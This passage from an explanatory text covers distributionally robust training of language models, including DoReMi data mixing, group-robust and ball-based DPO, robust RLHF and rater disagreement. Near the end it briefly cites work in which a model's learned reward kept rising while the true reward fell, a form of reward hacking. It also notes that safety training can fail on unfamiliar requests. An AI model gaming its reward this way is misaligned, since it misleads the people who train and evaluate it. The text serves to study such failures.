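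$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q:\ q(z)\le p(z)/\alpha}\ \sum_z q(z)\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\mid z\big]-H_z\Big)$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability the model gives to sentence $x$, and $q$ is a possible set of topic proportions in the target. With $\alpha=0.2$, no topic can exceed five times its original share.

The term $H_z$ estimates the lowest loss that any model could achieve on the topic. Suppose the model has a loss of 5.0 on news, where the best possible loss is 4.9, and 4.0 on reviews, where the best possible loss is 3.5. Training on these raw losses would concentrate on news, where the model can barely improve. Subtracting $H_z$ leaves 0.1 for news and 0.5 for reviews, so training concentrates on reviews instead.

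When reviews made up 10% of the training text, this method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, about half of the increase caused by adding news. It also lowered perplexity by about 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. That is encouraging, although hotel reviews are fairly similar to restaurant reviews. Choosing the wrong $\alpha$ raised perplexity by two to three points. The ordinary model still did better on some review sentences about accidents and locations.

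### Mixtures of sources

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, applied group DRO to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. The groups are sources of text, such as Wikipedia or computer code. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture of sources.
2. Train another small model with group DRO, and record how much weight each source receives.
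3. Average these weights over training, then train a large model in the ordinary way on text mixed in those proportions.

If $L_i$ is the average loss on source $i$, step 2 solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_i \alpha_i\big(L_i(\theta)-L_i(\text{reference})\big)$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Subtracting the reference model's loss has the same purpose as $H_z$.

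Xie and colleagues tested this on the Pile, a public collection with 22 sources, using small models with 280 million parameters and a large one with 8 billion. The share of one large web collection rose from 11.2% to 60.6%, while that of scientific preprints fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and it matched the default mixture's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Perplexity improved on every source, including those whose share had fallen.

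These efficiency gains are large, but they are not evidence of robustness to a stated shift. The worst-case search is used only to choose the mixture, so its guarantee does not extend to the large model.

Later studies also found the weights unstable. In *Chameleon* (2025), DoReMi gave preprints a weight of 25.1% after 1,000 steps of the small model's training and 5.7% after 10,000. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the weights can oscillate so much that they settle only after the search has used a large part of the training text. The weights may also not suit other models. In *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), one set of DoReMi weights lowered perplexity by 2.6% compared with the Pile's default weights, while another did no better than the default.

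*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several mixing methods, including DoReMi, on six combinations of sources. No existing method consistently beat using equal amounts of each source, and the worst result was 6.9 perplexity points higher than with equal amounts. The paper attributes this to wrong assumptions about how sources affect one another. For example, DoReMi's update assumes that training on a source lowers the loss on that source only, although web pages can clearly help a model predict Wikipedia. The paper's own method estimates these effects during training. It beat equal amounts on all six combinations, but only by 0.27 points on average.

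Source may also be the wrong way to group training text. A single web collection contains recipes, legal notices and product reviews, and weighting by source cannot change their shares separately. *Topic Over Source* (2025) proposes weighting by topic instead. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) cites experiments in which grouping by topic and format produced better models than grouping by source.

### Whose preferences count

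After pretraining, developers usually train a language model on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to get high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and minimizes

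$$L=-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ is the other one. $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probability of a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the probability before preference training, and $\beta$ is a constant.

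In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) sort the comparisons by which group of people they come from and minimize the DPO loss of the group with the highest loss. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups, so it covers changes in how much each group's preferences count.

Suppose 80% of the retailer's customers prefer a brief answer to a certain question and 20% prefer a detailed one. Ordinary DPO gives the two groups losses of 0.22 and 1.61. If the model cannot tell the groups apart, the min-max solution for this question gives both a loss of 0.69, which requires $h=0$. The relative probability of the two answers is then the same as before preference training, so the model keeps whatever preference it already had instead of compromising between the groups.

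Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by adding the group to the prompt, much as the road-sign company could add the country as an input. Their approach works only if the retailer knows each customer's group.

They tested the method on survey questions about subjects such as politics and religion, with 309 to 712 examples each from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred response was the most popular answer in that country. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters using a squared-loss variant of DPO. Robust training improved the worst group's loss and accuracy and narrowed the gaps between groups. If the paper numbers the groups in the order it lists the countries, the two that did worst were Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India or China. In that case, giving small groups more weight would not have solved the problem.

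In some simulations, however, the robust squared-loss version overfitted and chose worse responses than the ordinary version. Ramesh and colleagues also acknowledge that the method offers little advantage when groups are equal in size and difficulty, and that it can lower average performance.

It can also overlook minorities within a group. If 40% of a country chooses the most popular answer, training treats that answer as correct for the other 60% too. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) instead fits the distribution of beliefs within a group, then trains the model to give responses that match each belief, but this method needs a separate model for each group.

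### Balls around preference data

If the retailer does not know the groups, it can use a distance ball. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, place a Wasserstein or KL ball around the distribution of prompts, response pairs and preferences, and minimize the worst expected DPO loss within it. Solving this exactly is impractical for large models, so they approximate it:

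- For the Wasserstein ball, they add a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the data. Words have no gradient, so this requires a numerical representation of the text, in which "after" and "before" may lie close together.
- For the KL ball, they weight each comparison in proportion to $e^{L/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ gives more weight to comparisons with a high loss.

In one test, a small model was trained on simulated preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, and the preferences were then shifted towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the training preferences but got much worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions stayed stable. In another test, Llama models were trained on preferences from a reward model and tested on standard benchmarks, scored from 0 to 1.

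| Model size | Training | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3 billion | Wasserstein ball | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3 billion | KL ball, $\tau=0.005$ | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 8 billion | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8 billion | KL ball, $\tau=0.01$ | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

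Using the KL ball gave large gains on instructions and mathematics but lowered the larger model's multistep reasoning score by 0.08. After DPO, the larger model scored 0.03 on mathematics, below the smaller model's 0.08, which suggests that DPO damaged the larger model. Part of the gain may therefore come from avoiding this damage. The benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so results on them are weak evidence about changes in what people prefer.

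The settings for $\tau$ are extreme. At 0.005, a comparison whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a few wrong labels could dominate training. That was less likely here because each comparison was between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten responses. Real customers' preferences are much noisier. Robust training may also need more data. Halving the error bound that Xu and colleagues prove for their methods takes sixteen times as many comparisons, while halving the bound for ordinary DPO takes four times as many.

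*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) mainly addresses changes in the prompts. It uses total variation distance, in which a radius of $\rho$ lets a share $\rho$ of the total weight move. In a batch of 64 comparisons with $\rho=0.1$, the worst case moves a tenth of the total weight from the easiest comparisons to the hardest one, whose share rises from 1.6% to 11.6%.

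The experiments used models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, trained on one collection of preferences and tested on two others. Robust training made reward models more accurate on average, with a marked improvement on reasoning, and also improved the language models. Because the collections differ in several ways at once, the results do not show whether topic, wording or length of conversation mattered most. The retailer could find out by changing one of these at a time, for example by having staff reword or translate the same 500 questions.

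*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies KL and $\chi^2$ sets to spans of text within a response instead of to whole comparisons. It reports more consistent results on mathematics and coding tests under shift.

### Unknown sources, feedback and disagreement

All these methods need samples from the source distribution. The retailer has its own preference data, but if it buys access to a commercial model, the developer may not disclose the pretraining data. The retailer then cannot use DISDE or a transport distance to compare that data with its customers' questions. As with CLIP, it also cannot tell whether good answers in Portuguese, for example, come from generalization or from similar examples in the pretraining data. It can still compare this year's questions with last year's.

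Safety training has a similar weakness, since it can fail on ordinary-looking requests that differ from its training data.

A language model also changes the inputs it meets. The distribution of preference data has three parts:

$$P(x,y_1,y_2,c)=\mu(x)\,\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)\,P(c\mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi$ is the model that wrote the two responses, and $c$ is the person's choice between them. Preference training changes the model, so it soon writes responses unlike those people compared. Xu and colleagues call this an endogenous shift, as opposed to an exogenous one such as a change in users' tastes. Mandal and colleagues cite earlier work in which the learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell. Their method generates new responses during training, but a reward model trained on the old responses still scores them. The retailer would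 need to collect new comparisons from time to time.

The effect can build up over a conversation. If each reply has an independent 5% chance of confusing the customer, about 40% of conversations with ten replies contain at least one confusing reply. Even if the customers haven't changed, the message that follows a confusing reply may be unlike anything in the training data, so a ball around the original questions may not contain that message.

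The last difficulty is that people disagree about which response is better. *DARC* (2026) cites a growing body of work showing that this disagreement is systematic and that a good average score can hide persistent failures for some groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) builds five versions of a dataset from the same ratings, each with a different rule for resolving disagreement.

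For instance, suppose five people rate one answer 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, and another answer 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The first answer has the higher average, 3.4 against 3.2, and three of the five people prefer it. But the second answer ranks higher if answers are compared by their lowest rating. Switching between these rules would look like a Y|X-shift, even though nobody had changed their mind. The retailer therefore has to choose a rule before it can measure how far its customers' preferences have moved, and a distance between distributions doesn't determine which rule to choose.
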